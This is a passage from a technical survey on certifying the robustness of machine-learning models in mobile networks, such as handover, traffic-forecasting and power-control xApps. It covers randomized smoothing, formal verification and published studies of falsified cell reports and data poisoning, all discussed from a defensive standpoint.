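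All seven cells are blank in 10% of copies, where the model can only give a fixed default answer, so any other answer can appear in at most 90% of copies. That is enough to certify a prediction against one altered cell, but no blanking probability allows a certificate against two unless the leading answer is the default.

### Cells as linked nodes

Graph neural networks update each node with messages from its neighbours, so a two-layer network uses data from up to two links away. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) certifies such models against an attacker who controls a few nodes and can rewrite all their features. Of the published threat models discussed here, this one is closest to a limit on how many cells an attacker can alter.

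The method randomly deletes links and blanks whole nodes, then takes a majority vote. An altered node can affect the output only if at least one of its messages gets through. Let $b$ be the probability of blanking a node and $d$ that of deleting a link. If a single path of $h$ links joins the altered node to the target, a message arrives with probability

$$\Delta = (1-b)(1-d)^h.$$

With two possible answers, the leading one must win more than $1/2 + \Delta$ of the copies. For $b = 0.6$ and $d = 0.3$, this threshold is 78% if the altered node is a direct neighbour of the target and 70% if it is two links away. If the target itself is altered, deleting links cannot help, and the threshold is 90%.

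A mobile network has more paths than this, because two adjacent cells in a honeycomb layout share two neighbours and a message can also travel through either of them. For a model with two layers, these extra paths raise $\Delta$ from 0.28 to 0.37 and the requirement from 78% to 87%. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues found that removing links before training increased certifiable robustness while accuracy stayed high. An operator might do the same by linking each cell only to the neighbours it exchanges the most traffic with.

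The proof holds only if the list of links is correct. If an attacker can insert false neighbour relations, extra messages reach the target and the calculated $\Delta$ is too low. The method can also certify against only a limited number of altered nodes. With blanking alone, a certificate against three altered nodes requires $b$ above $0.5^{1/3}$, so the method has to hide more than 79% of all nodes, however consistent the model's predictions are.

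### When every cell has its own output

A capacity forecaster or power controller returns one output for each cell and computes all of them from the same input. An attacker who wants to change many outputs therefore has to do so with a single false input.

Suppose a model makes a separate decision for each of 100 cells, using data from that cell and its six neighbours. An attacker who alters one cell can affect at most seven decisions, so at least 93 stay unchanged. Certifying each decision separately may still fail all 100 times, because for every decision there is some cell whose data could change it. A collective certificate considers all the decisions together and gives a lower bound on how many stay unchanged under any single perturbation of their shared input.

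Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, express the difference as an inequality. If $I_n(\tilde{X})$ is 1 when output $n$ has a certificate for the altered input $\tilde{X}$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\min_{\tilde{X}} \sum_n I_n(\tilde{X}) \;\ge\; \sum_n \min_{\tilde{X}} I_n(\tilde{X}).$$

The right-hand side lets the attacker use a different false input against every output, which gives the attacker powers that nobody has.

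In the example with 100 cells, no output depends on distant data. In many models, each output depends on all the data, but mainly on what is nearby. Localized smoothing suits these models because it gives each output its own noise, weak on the cells that matter most to that output and strong on the others. Each output's certificate then covers an ellipsoid, as with BARS's separate noise for each feature. An optimization program searches for the division of the attacker's budget that breaks the most certificates.

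Two cells, A and B, each have one output and one RSRP value. Each output has noise of 4 dB on its own cell and 12 dB on the other, and its leading answer has $p = 0.989$. An attacker needs a shift of 9.2 dB to break either certificate alone. Breaking both takes a shift of 8.7 dB in each cell, for a combined L2 size of 12.3 dB. If the attacker's budget is 10 dB, certifying the outputs separately guarantees neither of them, but the collective certificate guarantees that at least one will not change.

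Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. In one setting, counting separate certificates gave no guarantee beyond an L2 radius of 0.45, and the collective calculation extended this to 1.15. However, the method needed 153,600 copies of each image, because they divided the image into 15 regions with different noise and used 10,240 copies per region. With the same number of copies, ordinary smoothing did better over most of the range, and localized smoothing kept an advantage mainly for the most accurate models. On a citation network divided into five groups, localized smoothing remained ahead with equal samples, and in some cases its accuracy was more than seven percentage points higher.

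Cells in a mobile network also depend mostly on their surroundings, so the method could plausibly apply to them. The published version limits the total size of the change or the number of flipped bits. An operator could add a limit on how many cells are changed, but would also have to limit the change inside each cell, because Gaussian noise of any finite strength cannot protect an output against unlimited changes to a cell it depends on.

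### What road-traffic forecasts show about averages

Road-traffic forecasting has a similar structure. A graph model reads speeds from hundreds of road sensors and predicts the speed at each one. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, derive a limit on the damage from altering some of the sensors. If the attacker alters $\eta$ nodes with a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$, the total squared change in the output is at most

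$$(\lambda \beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ describe the model's weights and activation function. Doubling the number of altered nodes doubles the limit, while doubling $C$ in a two-layer model multiplies it by 16. Dense connections can therefore add more risk than a few extra compromised sensors.

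The limit is very loose, though. With six neighbours, two layers and $\lambda\beta = 1$, it allows the output to change by up to 36 times the input change. It also depends on $\varepsilon$, so it gives no guarantee when a sensor can report any value.

The attacks themselves give a better idea of what happens in practice. When Liu and colleagues altered 10% of the 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, the average error rose from 1.98 to 6.13 mph. Accuracy fell by up to 47% at neighbouring sensors whose readings had not been altered. Training on similar attacks reduced the error under attack to about 2.5 mph.

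Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that both the attack and the measure were unrealistic. Someone trying to divert traffic would control a few sensors and care about one stretch of road. Zhang attacked a corridor of five connected sensors in the same Bay Area data. For one model, the forecast error in the corridor rose from 2 to 29 mph while the network-wide error barely changed, because an extra 27 mph at five sensors adds only 0.4 mph to the average if the other 320 forecasts stay the same.

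Zhang then made the false readings resemble real congestion, altering the corridor and the sensors next to it. Another model's corridor error reached 41.1 mph. Training against attacks of limited size reduced it only to 39.7 mph, but training on the congestion-like attack itself reduced it to 14.3 mph. Adding a detector that compares each sensor with its neighbours reduced it to 11.9 mph. These results are for particular attacks, so a stronger attack could do more damage.

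A collective certificate, like an average, can hide local damage. Even if 93 of 100 cells are guaranteed to keep their decisions, the other seven might surround a hospital. The program of Schuchardt and colleagues can count over any chosen set of outputs, so an operator could compute a separate guarantee for each important area.

### When the unaltered cells change too

A cell budget assumes that altering one cell leaves the other cells' records unchanged. Whether it does depends on how the attacker alters that cell.

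If the attacker falsifies a record on its way to the model, the physical network and the other records are unchanged at that moment. A certified decision also stays the same, so the false record has no further effect through that model. Without a certificate, the model may move devices to neighbouring cells, which raises the loads of those cells. The next input then contains several changed records, of which only one is false.

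Physical attacks break the assumption that an attacker can alter only a limited number of cells. Jamming one cell or filling it with real traffic can push devices into neighbouring cells, and changing its transmit power alters the interference around it. In Al-Eryani's model of cell loads, load that one cell sheds moves to its neighbours. Al-Eryani also points out that an attacker can create poor radio conditions that a phone then reports truthfully. Authentication does not detect this attack because the report is genuine.

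Coupling between cells can also help the defender, because correct measurements from neighbouring cells carry information about a cell whose measurement is falsified. Al-Eryani considers a ring of six cells with one measurement per cell based on phone reports, plus a few counters that the base stations compute themselves. With two counters, the monitor tolerates one falsified measurement. With three, it can compute the state of the ring from the counters alone, so all six phone-based measurements may be false. These results assume an accurate linear model of how load moves. They also exclude a compromised base station, which is the kind of attack a cell budget is meant to describe.

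One option is to count every affected cell as altered. In the seven-cell example, jamming the central cell would then count as altering all seven cells, leaving nothing to certify. A less drastic option is to allow any change in one cell and small changes in the rest. The proof for blanked cells extends to this case if the visible cells also receive Gaussian noise. When the altered cell is blank, only the small changes remain, and the usual Gaussian argument covers them. The condition is the same as in hierarchical smoothing, with $\varepsilon$ measuring the total change in the other cells.

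Suppose the method blanks each cell with probability 85%, the noise on RSRP is 8 dB, and the other six cells may each shift by 3 dB. The leading answer then needs 89% of the copies, compared with 65% if the other cells cannot change. But all seven cells are blank in 32% of copies, so only the default answer can reach 89%. Lowering the blanking probability to 72% doesn't solve this, because the requirement rises to 94% and an answer other than the default can win at most 90%. Increasing the noise to 16 dB as well lowers the requirement to 88%, but that leaves a narrow margin for a model that sees about two cells per copy, each with a very unreliable signal strength.

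## Certifying the effect on the network instead of an unchanged output

Most of the certificates so far guarantee that the model gives the same answer for every altered input. An operator often needs a guarantee about the effect on the network instead. If a false report sends a phone to the second-best cell and the call continues, nobody notices. A capacity forecast that is only 2% too low can leave a slice with less capacity than the operator promised in a service agreement, while one that is 10% too high only wastes some capacity.

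### A set of acceptable cells

An alternative is to specify which outputs are acceptable. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) defines a specification as a condition on the input paired with a condition that the output must then meet. A robustness certificate is the special case in which the input is close to an observed one and the output must not change.

For the seven-cell handover model, let $X$ be the true records, $S(X)$ the reports that the model might receive in their place, and $f$ the model. The certificate requires

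$$f(\tilde{X}) \in A(X) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{X} \in S(X),$$

where $A(X)$ is the set of acceptable cells. In this invented example, a cell is acceptable if it is not barred, its signal is within 6 dB of the strongest open cell, and its load is at most 90%. The set depends on the true records, because a phone suffers from the signal it really has.

| Cell | True RSRP | True load | Acceptable |
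|---|---|---|---|
| A | −84 dBm | 60% | yes |
| B | −87 dBm | 70% | yes |
| C | −82 dBm | 97% | no, nearly full |
| D | −101 dBm | 20% | no, too weak |

None of these cells is barred, and the other three are weaker than D. Errors of 3 dB can make the model choose B over A, which breaks an unchanged-output certificate but does no harm. The same is true if an attacker marks A as barred and the model chooses B, as in the earlier cell-budget example.

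The new definition doesn't help if the attacker raises D's reported signal to −70 dBm. A model that relies on the report will choose D, and the phone will get a weak signal. To be certified against this attack, the model would need other evidence about D, such as earlier measurements.

If the original choice is acceptable, an unchanged-output certificate implies the new one for the same set of inputs. The reverse does not hold, and the difference can be large. Suppose that smoothing with 4 dB of noise on RSRP gives A 48% of the votes, B 47%, and all other cells together 5%. No cell has a majority, so the usual method abstains. But if the controller simply picks the cell with the most votes, an unacceptable cell cannot win while those cells have less than a third of the votes between them, because either A or B must then have more than a third. By the Gaussian argument, a change $\delta$ can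 raise their combined share to at most

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{4}\right),$$

which stays below one third for any change smaller than about 4.9 dB.

The definition also excludes a model that is stable but wrong, such as one that always chooses C, which would pass any test for an unchanged output.

### Bounding each layer and splitting cases

A verifier usually looks for a counterexample, which is an allowed input whose output breaks the property (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. In the handover example, it would check, for each unacceptable cell, whether any allowed report gives that cell a score at least as high as both A's and B's.

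A tiny invented network illustrates the method. Its input $x$ is an RSRP error between −2 and 2 dB, and its output is A's lead over D:

$$y = 1.2 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x+1).$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The property holds if $y$ is always positive.

The simplest verifier tracks only the lowest and highest values of each term. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second at most 3, so the lead is at least $1.2 - 3 = -1.8$. This bound is too loose to prove that the lead stays positive, because it combines a low first term with a high second term, and no single $x$ produces both.

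Linear bounds keep some of the connection between the terms. On this range, the second ReLU lies below the line $0.75(x+2)$ and the first lies above $0.375x$. When the verifier substitutes these lines into the formula, $x$ cancels and the bound improves to −0.3, which is still not enough.

The verifier then splits the problem at $x = 0$, where the first ReLU changes its behaviour. For $x \ge 0$, both ReLUs return their inputs and the lead is $x + 0.2$. For $x \le 0$, the first ReLU is zero, and a new line for the second gives a lead of at least 0.2. The lead is at least 0.2 in both cases, so the property holds.

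Splitting on every ReLU whose sign is uncertain always gives an exact answer eventually, but $n$ such ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ cases. Modern tools avoid checking most of these cases. NeuralSAT, an entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records the reason to skip other combinations that fail in the same way.

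### Integer codes and labels

A phone reports RSRP in whole decibels, so a verifier that treats it as continuous may find a failure that cannot occur. If the first term in the example is changed to $2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, the lead falls to −0.3 at an error of half a decibel, but it is at least 0.2 at each of the five possible whole-number errors.

The most direct remedy is to try every input. Errors of up to 3 dB in seven RSRP codes give $7^7 = 823{,}543$ combinations, which a small network can process offline. Also allowing any one of the 98 discrete changes raises the total to about 82 million, even assuming load is known exactly.

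A solver can also represent the discrete inputs exactly. It encodes the frequency band as four 0-or-1 variables that must add up to 1, so the search never includes half a band or two bands at once. RSRP becomes an integer variable, and load stays continuous. Mixed-integer solvers accept all three kinds of variable together, although each discrete variable adds another possible split to the search.

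For the handover model, combining the two methods is probably the most practical. The operator would again go through the original input and its 98 discrete changes, but run a verifier on the RSRP and load ranges for each. That takes 99 runs for each unacceptable cell, and every proof covers a whole range of signal errors.

### Verified wireless models

The most detailed wireless example is *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which studies a pair of networks that send images by radio. The first network turns an image directly into radio symbols, and the second, the decoder at the receiver, reconstructs the image from the symbols that arrive. Small changes in the reconstructed image are acceptable, so the property to be verified limits the average error per pixel value instead of requiring an identical output.

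The input set allows random noise to shift each coordinate of a symbol by up to three standard deviations, and an error in the receiver's channel estimate to rotate all the symbols by the same angle, up to 10 degrees. The three decoders have 7,700, 29,100 and 143,400 parameters.

Le and colleagues built 350 test cases for the largest decoder at the widest angle by combining ten images, five noise levels and seven error limits. The limits ranged from 0.25 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

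| Training of the decoder | How the verifier represents the rotation | Cases certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | either way | 0 |
| With a penalty on sensitivity | separate range for each symbol | 19 (5%) |
| With a penalty on sensitivity | one shared rotation | 192 (55%) |

The proofs used linear bounds and took about 0.1 seconds per query, while simple interval bounds certified nothing. The sensitivity penalty lowered image quality by about 2 decibels. The limits are also loose. A plain grey picture is never wrong by more than 0.5 on this scale and would probably satisfy them for many photographs.

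The tenfold gain from the shared rotation suggests a method for handover. Suppose a badly calibrated phone reads every cell's RSRP too high or too low by the same amount, up to 3 dB. Giving each of the seven cells its own range would let the difference between two cells change by up to 6 dB, although a shared error leaves it unchanged. An engineer could instead add a layer in front of the model that applies one unknown shift to all seven codes.

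Le and colleagues also sent ten images over a real radio link, 30 times each. The largest error was 0.082, below the largest certified limit of 0.128. But the limits are guaranteed only when the noise in every coordinate stays within three standard deviations. Each coordinate stays within that range 99.7% of the time, and the largest decoder takes 512 coordinates as input. If their noise is independent, as the channel model assumes, all 512 stay in range in only about 25% of transmissions. Covering 99% of transmissions would require a range of about 4.3 standard deviations, which would loosen the bounds.

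This study covers a single link with continuous inputs, so it tests neither of the difficulties in the handover model. Le and colleagues mention related proofs for a network that selects antennas and another that predicts mobile traffic. They also mention their own 2026 work on power control in massive MIMO, where a base station serves users through many antennas. They describe these earlier studies as certifying either a discrete decision or a single number under one source of noise.

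In power control, a natural measure of harm is whether the allocation breaks the constraints of the power-allocation problem. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) counts an attack as successful only if the network outputs such an infeasible allocation. The model's input covers several cells, with two position coordinates for every user in each, but these coordinates are continuous. The paper tests attacks and a defence but does not prove robustness. A feasible allocation could still give some users very poor service, so an operator would also want the certified property to include a minimum data rate.

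An attacker can use the same bounds. In *FGGM* (2025), Le, Duong and colleagues attack a learned scheduler that decides which users in one cell may transmit together. They use a verification method to bound the scheduler's outputs over a range of victims' data, then look for false channel reports that work throughout that range. The inputs are again continuous. A defender could use the same calculation to prove a minimum level of access for honest users.

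### Forecasts and other numerical outputs

Smoothing can also certify numerical outputs against an acceptable range. Suppose a model makes a forecast from the loads of several cells, and any forecast between 80 and 100 Mbit/s meets the service agreement without wasting much capacity. The Gaussian bound on the leading class's share of the votes also applies to the share $p$ of noisy copies of the input whose forecast falls in that range. Research on certified regression in 2024 used this probabilistic notion of a valid output.

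With $p = 99\%$ and noise of 5 percentage points on each load, a change of total size 5 leaves at least 91% of the copies' forecasts in range. The operator must then combine these forecasts into one, and the median is the safest choice. It stays between 80 and 100 Mbit/s as long as more than half of the forecasts do, which holds for any change smaller than $5 \times 2.33 \approx 11.6$ points. The average doesn't have this protection, because if the other 9% of copies forecast zero, it could fall to 73 Mbit/s and breach the agreement.

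Some models return several numbers, such as a transmit power for each of seven cells. Center smoothing, a 2021 method for structured outputs, handles these with any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. It returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the noisy outputs.

The guarantee against changes of size $\varepsilon$ uses a radius $R$ such that the ball of radius $R$ around the original centre contains more than a share $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ of the outputs. After the attack, that ball still contains more than half of them. The new smallest ball has radius at most $R$ and also contains more than half, so the two balls overlap and the centre has moved by at most $2R$.

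For example, let the noise and the attacker's change both have size 4 dB. If slightly more than 84.1% of the noisy power settings lie within 1 dB of the centre, the smoothed setting can move by at most 2 dB. In practice, this share is estimated from samples, so the guarantee also needs a confidence bound. The guarantee limits how far the setting moves, not the harm that results, but the operator can check whether every setting within 2 dB of the smoothed one meets the power limits.

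### Writing the property

Someone has to define which effects on the network are acceptable, and it is easy to get this wrong. A rule that only requires the phone to keep a strong signal still lets it connect to a full cell, and a range that is too wide allows almost any output. Jin and colleagues argue that handwritten specifications are often incomplete, ambiguous or wrong in unusual cases. Their system, AutoSpec, learns specifications from data instead.

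AutoSpec trains a decision tree on past inputs and correct outputs. Each path through the tree defines a box in the input space, and the examples inside that box determine the expected output. Jin and colleagues tested this on uplink throughput data from an O-RAN testbed, where the task was to predict the next value from four past values. Experts had written rules for the same task, including one that a steady rise should continue.

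| Source of the specifications | Test points covered | Correct among those covered |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 39% | 90% |
| AutoSpec | 99.97% | 72% |
| Equal-sized boxes | 99.5% | 78% |

The coverage is impressive, but the simple grid of equal boxes did slightly better overall. The grid would not scale to the handover model's 56 inputs, since dividing each into ten would make $10^{56}$ boxes.

An accuracy of 72% is too low for a safety rule. The real throughput fell outside the specified range in more than a quarter of the covered cases, so a model that predicted throughput perfectly would violate the specification in those cases. AutoSpec describes what usually happened in the data, which is different from what an operator can tolerate.

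AutoSpec also attaches a statistical guarantee to each specification. With 50,000 examples, the specification's true accuracy should be at most 0.55 percentage points below its measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. But this accuracy counts every example outside the specification's box as correct. If a box contains 1% of the data and its rule is wrong every time, the specification still scores 99%. The proof assumes the specification is fixed in advance, although AutoSpec builds it from the same examples it uses to measure accuracy.

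The learned rules are more useful for finding suspicious behaviour. When Jin and colleagues checked a small throughput predictor against them, the verifier found a case in which throughput had risen steadily but the predictor forecast a sharp fall. An engineer can then decide whether such a case is a fault. For the handover model, the operator could start with a few firm rules about barring, signal and load, and use learned rules to look for gaps.

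### Checking a cell-switching policy over time

Model checking can express some kinds of harm more directly, because it follows a system through all its possible states. *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an xApp that puts idle cells on standby to save energy. The model has three cells and nine user devices, which switch on and off at random. When a device switches on, it joins an operating cell with free capacity if there is one, and otherwise wakes a cell on standby.

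They used PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of events in such a system. The properties included the long-run power consumption and the lowest probability that a device gets a connection within a given time, taken over all states in which the device is on but unconnected.

In the basic setting, an average of 2.27 of the three cells were operating. Most devices had at least a 97% chance of connecting within four time units, but two had only about a 50% chance even after 20. Only one cell could reach those two, and it had room for only five of the six devices in its area. When every cell had room for six, one of the two devices, which Metere and colleagues examined more closely, was very likely to connect within four units, and one of the three cells was hardly ever needed. An average over all nine devices could have hidden the two devices' low chance of connecting.

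This is the closest match so far to the handover example's inputs, because it covers several cells and every state is discrete. However, PRISM checked a fixed switching rule rather than a neural network. Metere and colleagues assume that a learned model supplies the probabilities of devices switching on and off, but they do not model that predictor or the effects of its errors. They also leave out RSRP by assuming that every possible connection is strong enough.

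Lu and colleagues see this kind of analysis as a way to check an xApp's design before an operator admits the xApp to the network. Its main limitation is the number of states. Each device in the model has up to eight, so nine devices allow up to $8^9$, or 134 million, combinations before counting the cells, and each additional device multiplies that number by eight. PRISM can simulate random runs instead of examining every state, but simulation gives approximate results and does not suit long-run averages.

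### One safe decision and the control loop

Most of the proofs in this section concern a single output, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its later inputs. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), correctness therefore depends on how the policy and its environment interact over time, which ordinary neural network verification does not cover.

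In the handover example, A and B are both acceptable, so a model that moves a phone back and forth between them every second would satisfy the property each time, even though the interruptions could ruin a call. Adding the time since the last handover to the input and forbidding a quick return would prevent this particular fault.

Decisions that are safe individually can also be harmful together. Suppose a cell has a load of 85% and each new phone adds one percentage point. If the model handles 30 phones before the load report updates, it may send all of them to that cell, because each decision would raise the reported load only to 86%, which is below the 90% limit. The actual load would then be 115% of the cell's capacity. Other applications can cause similar problems. For example, Lu and colleagues describe conflicts between xApps that control the same base station or linked radio resources.

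Control theory offers a way to extend a proof about one step to all later steps. The engineer defines a safe region of network states and proves that, from every state in it and for every allowed report, the next state is also in the region. A network that starts in the region therefore stays there. A function that marks the boundary of such a region is called a barrier function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to use a neural network verifier to check these conditions, and conditions that ensure a system settles after a disturbance.

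Predicting the next state is the hard part for a mobile network. The proof would need limits on how many phones can arrive between two decisions, how quickly signals can change and what other xApps may do. Narrow limits would exclude some real events, such as a crowd leaving a stadium. Very wide limits would allow a single step to overload almost any cell, so there might be no useful safe region.

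## What attack studies show can be changed in mobile-network data

A guarantee about the effect on the network still needs a perturbation set, and the first difference between the rival certificates is what that set contains: small changes to every input, complete changes to a few features, or entirely false records from one or two cells. Published attacks are the best evidence so far of which of these happen in mobile networks, although none of the experiments below took place in an operator's live network.

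How many values an attacker can reach depends on the attack route. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) assumes that the near-real-time controller is trustworthy and describes two routes. An attacker can alter reports on the E2 interface, which links base stations to the controller, or take over a base-station node and send false reports from it. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) makes the same assumption and adds that reports typically arrive once a second. A survey of O-RAN data, *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), also lists malicious applications and inconsistent configuration changes.

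### A cell that misreports its own indicators

*Rogue Cell* (2025) presents an attack called APATE on a traffic-steering xApp. In a simulated network of six cells and 50 user devices, one or two rogue cells send false values for their own performance indicators, some of which are whole-number counts of devices. The xApp then steers more devices to the rogue cells. A single rogue cell served an average of 10.61 devices, up from 4.27. With two rogue cells, a neighbouring honest cell lost about half of its devices.

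A budget of one or two cells describes this attack best. The attacker controls a whole record, including the counts, and the false values need not be close to the true ones. Even a small budget can cause difficulty, since a vote over pairs of cells cannot certify anything against two rogue cells out of six.

The same work proposes a detector, MARRS, which reached an accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 score of 0.978 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught). If such a detector screens the data first, the certificate only has to cover false reports that the detector would miss. But an attacker who knew about MARRS could send milder falsehoods than APATE does, and the certificate would still have to cover those.

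### Altered signal reports

In *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024) attack an xApp that uses a graph neural network to choose cells for devices near cell edges. They simulate six cells and 50 devices, and measure harm by the coverage rate, which is the data rate that 95% of devices exceed. Without an attack, the xApp's coverage rate is 54% higher than under a simple rule that assigns each device to the cell with the strongest signal.

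The attacker tries to crowd devices into the same cell. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose this goal because moving a device to its second-best cell might do little harm, which is also the argument for certifying a set of acceptable cells. The attacker knows the model in all four of these cases:

| What the attacker alters | Largest change to each value | Drop in coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
| RSRP reports of all 50 devices | 9 dB | about 13% |
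| RSRP reports of 10 devices | 20 dB | 15% |
| RSRP reports of 20 devices | 20 dB | 22% |
| The inputs the xApp computes from RSRP | 6.4% of the scale | 48% |

The last row is the least informative about certificates, although it looks the most alarming. It assumes that the attacker controls the xApp, and such an attacker could replace its decisions directly. The computed inputs are also sums of data rates, so one RSRP value affects several of them. A norm ball around these inputs therefore contains combinations that no signals could produce.

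The other rows represent interference with the signals that devices measure. A norm ball in decibels suits the first. The middle two also need a limit on the number of devices, much like hierarchical smoothing with one row per device instead of per cell.

This set is harder to certify than to describe. Ten devices each report six cells, so changing all 60 values by 20 dB gives an L2 size of $20\sqrt{60} \approx 155$ dB. Even if 99.9% of noisy copies gave the same output, Gaussian smoothing of every report would need noise with a standard deviation of about 50 dB. Small errors across many reports also require substantial noise. An error of 3 dB in all 300 reports has an L2 size of 52 dB and would need noise of 17 dB. A verifier that gives each report its own range avoids this particular problem because it doesn't combine the errors into one distance.

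Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two kinds of defensive training, and both recovered about 15% in coverage rate. One kept its advantage up to changes of 21 dB. They left a rigorous analysis of the guarantees to future work.

RSRP can also be wrong even when no device falsifies its reports. *Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) describes an attacker who imitates a base station. Uncompromised phones measure the fake station's signal and report it over their encrypted connections. If the signal looks strong enough, the serving base station starts a handover to the fake station.

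It helps to picture the RSRP values as a grid with a row for each device and a column for each cell:

- A dishonest phone can change its own row.
- An imitation base station can change one column, for every phone close enough to receive it.
- A rogue serving cell can change the rows of all the devices it serves, because the devices send their measurements through it.

A cell budget fits the imitation base station well, but it fits the rogue serving cell only if the operator counts data by the cell that supplies it. In the seven-cell handover example, the serving cell passes on the RSRP of all seven cells, so an attacker who controls it could alter part of every record. APATE's rogue cells falsified only their own indicators, so that experiment does not show how much more harm an attacker could do by also falsifying other cells' data.

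### False entries in the controller's database

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an application that the operator has already admitted to the controller. It can write to the database from which other applications read their inputs, perhaps because someone set its permissions too broadly. It doesn't know how the other applications' models work, but it can observe their inputs and outputs and train a copy.

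One target is an xApp that detects interference. One version reads an image of the radio spectrum, and another reads four values: signal-to-interference ratio, bitrate, block error rate and the index of the modulation and coding scheme. On a testbed with real radio transmissions, computing a tailored change to one spectrum image took 1.4 or 4 seconds, depending on which copied model was used. The xApp decides in under a second, so the attacker would have missed 64.5% or 87.5% of the images.

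An attacker has little time to compute changes during the attack, so Gajjar and colleagues prepared a single change in advance and added it to every input. With their most effective copied model and a limit of 0.1 on the change to each value, the xApp was still right about 99% of the time. With a limit of 0.5, its accuracy fell to 37%. The time constraint does not limit the size of a change prepared in advance.

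The second target is an rApp that saves power by switching off extra cells when demand is low. Its inputs are the share of radio resources in use in its own sector's cells and in neighbouring ones. When the attacker used one of the copied models, a prepared change altered 25% of the rApp's decisions at a limit of 0.1 and 90% at a limit of 0.5. In an emulated network with three wide-area cells and six extra ones, the attacker made the rApp switch off two of the extra cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the wide-area cell that covered the same place, and throughput dropped sharply.

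Gajjar and colleagues used norm balls to limit the changes in their tests, but an attacker whose application has write permission can enter any value and stays within 0.1 or 0.5 only to avoid notice. Some small changes are also easier to catch than large ones. The modulation index is a whole number, so adding 0.1 produces a value that a simple format check could reject, while replacing it with another valid index would pass.

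A rule-based set fits better here, with the database permissions as the rules, so that it contains every valid value of every field an untrusted application can write. If an application can write only one cell's record, the set is a cell budget. If it supplies one indicator for the whole network, it can falsify that indicator in every cell, and a cell budget of one or two would not cover the attack. If it can write everything, only a model that ignores its inputs could be certified. The operator can shrink the set by withdrawing permissions, which is probably easier than making the model robust to the larger set.

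### Real traffic that misleads a forecast

*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) studies an attacker who changes the load itself. The attacker's own devices send extra traffic, or disconnect after a period of steady use. The forecaster uses the last six load values to estimate how much capacity the next period will need.

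This attacker faces time constraints that don't arise in attacks on images. The attacker can change only the current value, because past values are fixed. The input windows overlap, so a value altered now also enters the next five forecasts. Future load is unknown, so the attacker has to estimate it before choosing whether to raise or lower the current value.

Miermont and colleagues limited each change to 10% of peak traffic and simulated the attacker's estimates by adding noise to the true future load. With fairly accurate estimates, the results were:

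| Dataset | Average loss, before and after | Service violations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Milan, 25 areas, every 10 minutes | 0.13 and 0.31 | 2.9% and 10.5% |
| ITU, 30 cells, every hour | 0.13 and 0.23 | 2.3% and 4.4% |

A violation is a forecast below the actual demand. The loss adds about 1 for each violation and a smaller amount that depends on the spare capacity. The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts, 21% in Milan and 17% in the ITU data. Milan had more violations because more of its forecasts had been only just above demand. A certificate that the output stays unchanged would give similar results for the two models, whereas a limit on under-forecasting would show the difference.

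This is the clearest case for a norm ball because the inputs are continuous and share a unit, and the radius corresponds to the amount of traffic the attacker can add or withdraw. The attacker can act at every step, so all six values in a window may eventually be wrong by up to 10% of the peak. The possible inputs therefore form an L-infinity ball with negative loads removed.

The ball gives the attacker slightly too much power, because it lets them choose all six values together with full knowledge of the future. The overlap between windows matters more when an operator wants a guarantee about a whole series of forecasts, because certifying each forecast separately would let the attacker use a different false value for the same moment in each window. A collective certificate over time could require that value to be the same in all six windows.

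Each model's input was the load history of one cell or, in the Milan data, one map square, so the study provides no evidence for or against a cell budget.

### Journeys that could not happen

*Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a model whose main inputs are labels identifying the base stations a device has visited. In the simulation, cloned devices share one subscriber identity and connect in turn at different places. To the network, they appear to be a single subscriber moving between these places, sometimes faster than anyone could travel.

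With 10,000 ordinary subscribers and 100 adversarial devices, average accuracy fell from 75% to 40%, but the predictions for the ordinary subscribers did not change. The model handles each subscriber's history separately, so the average fell only because it included the attackers' unpredictable journeys. A certificate for an ordinary subscriber's prediction would still have held. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that the operator may see the lower average and retrain the model on the false journeys. None of the kinds of certificate described so far covers such retraining.

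An L0 budget on the visited base stations would cover a few false entries in one history. A rule-based perturbation set could be smaller because it could exclude journeys at impossible speeds, but such journeys did reach the model in this study. A rule can safely exclude inputs only if the network enforces it before the data reaches the model.

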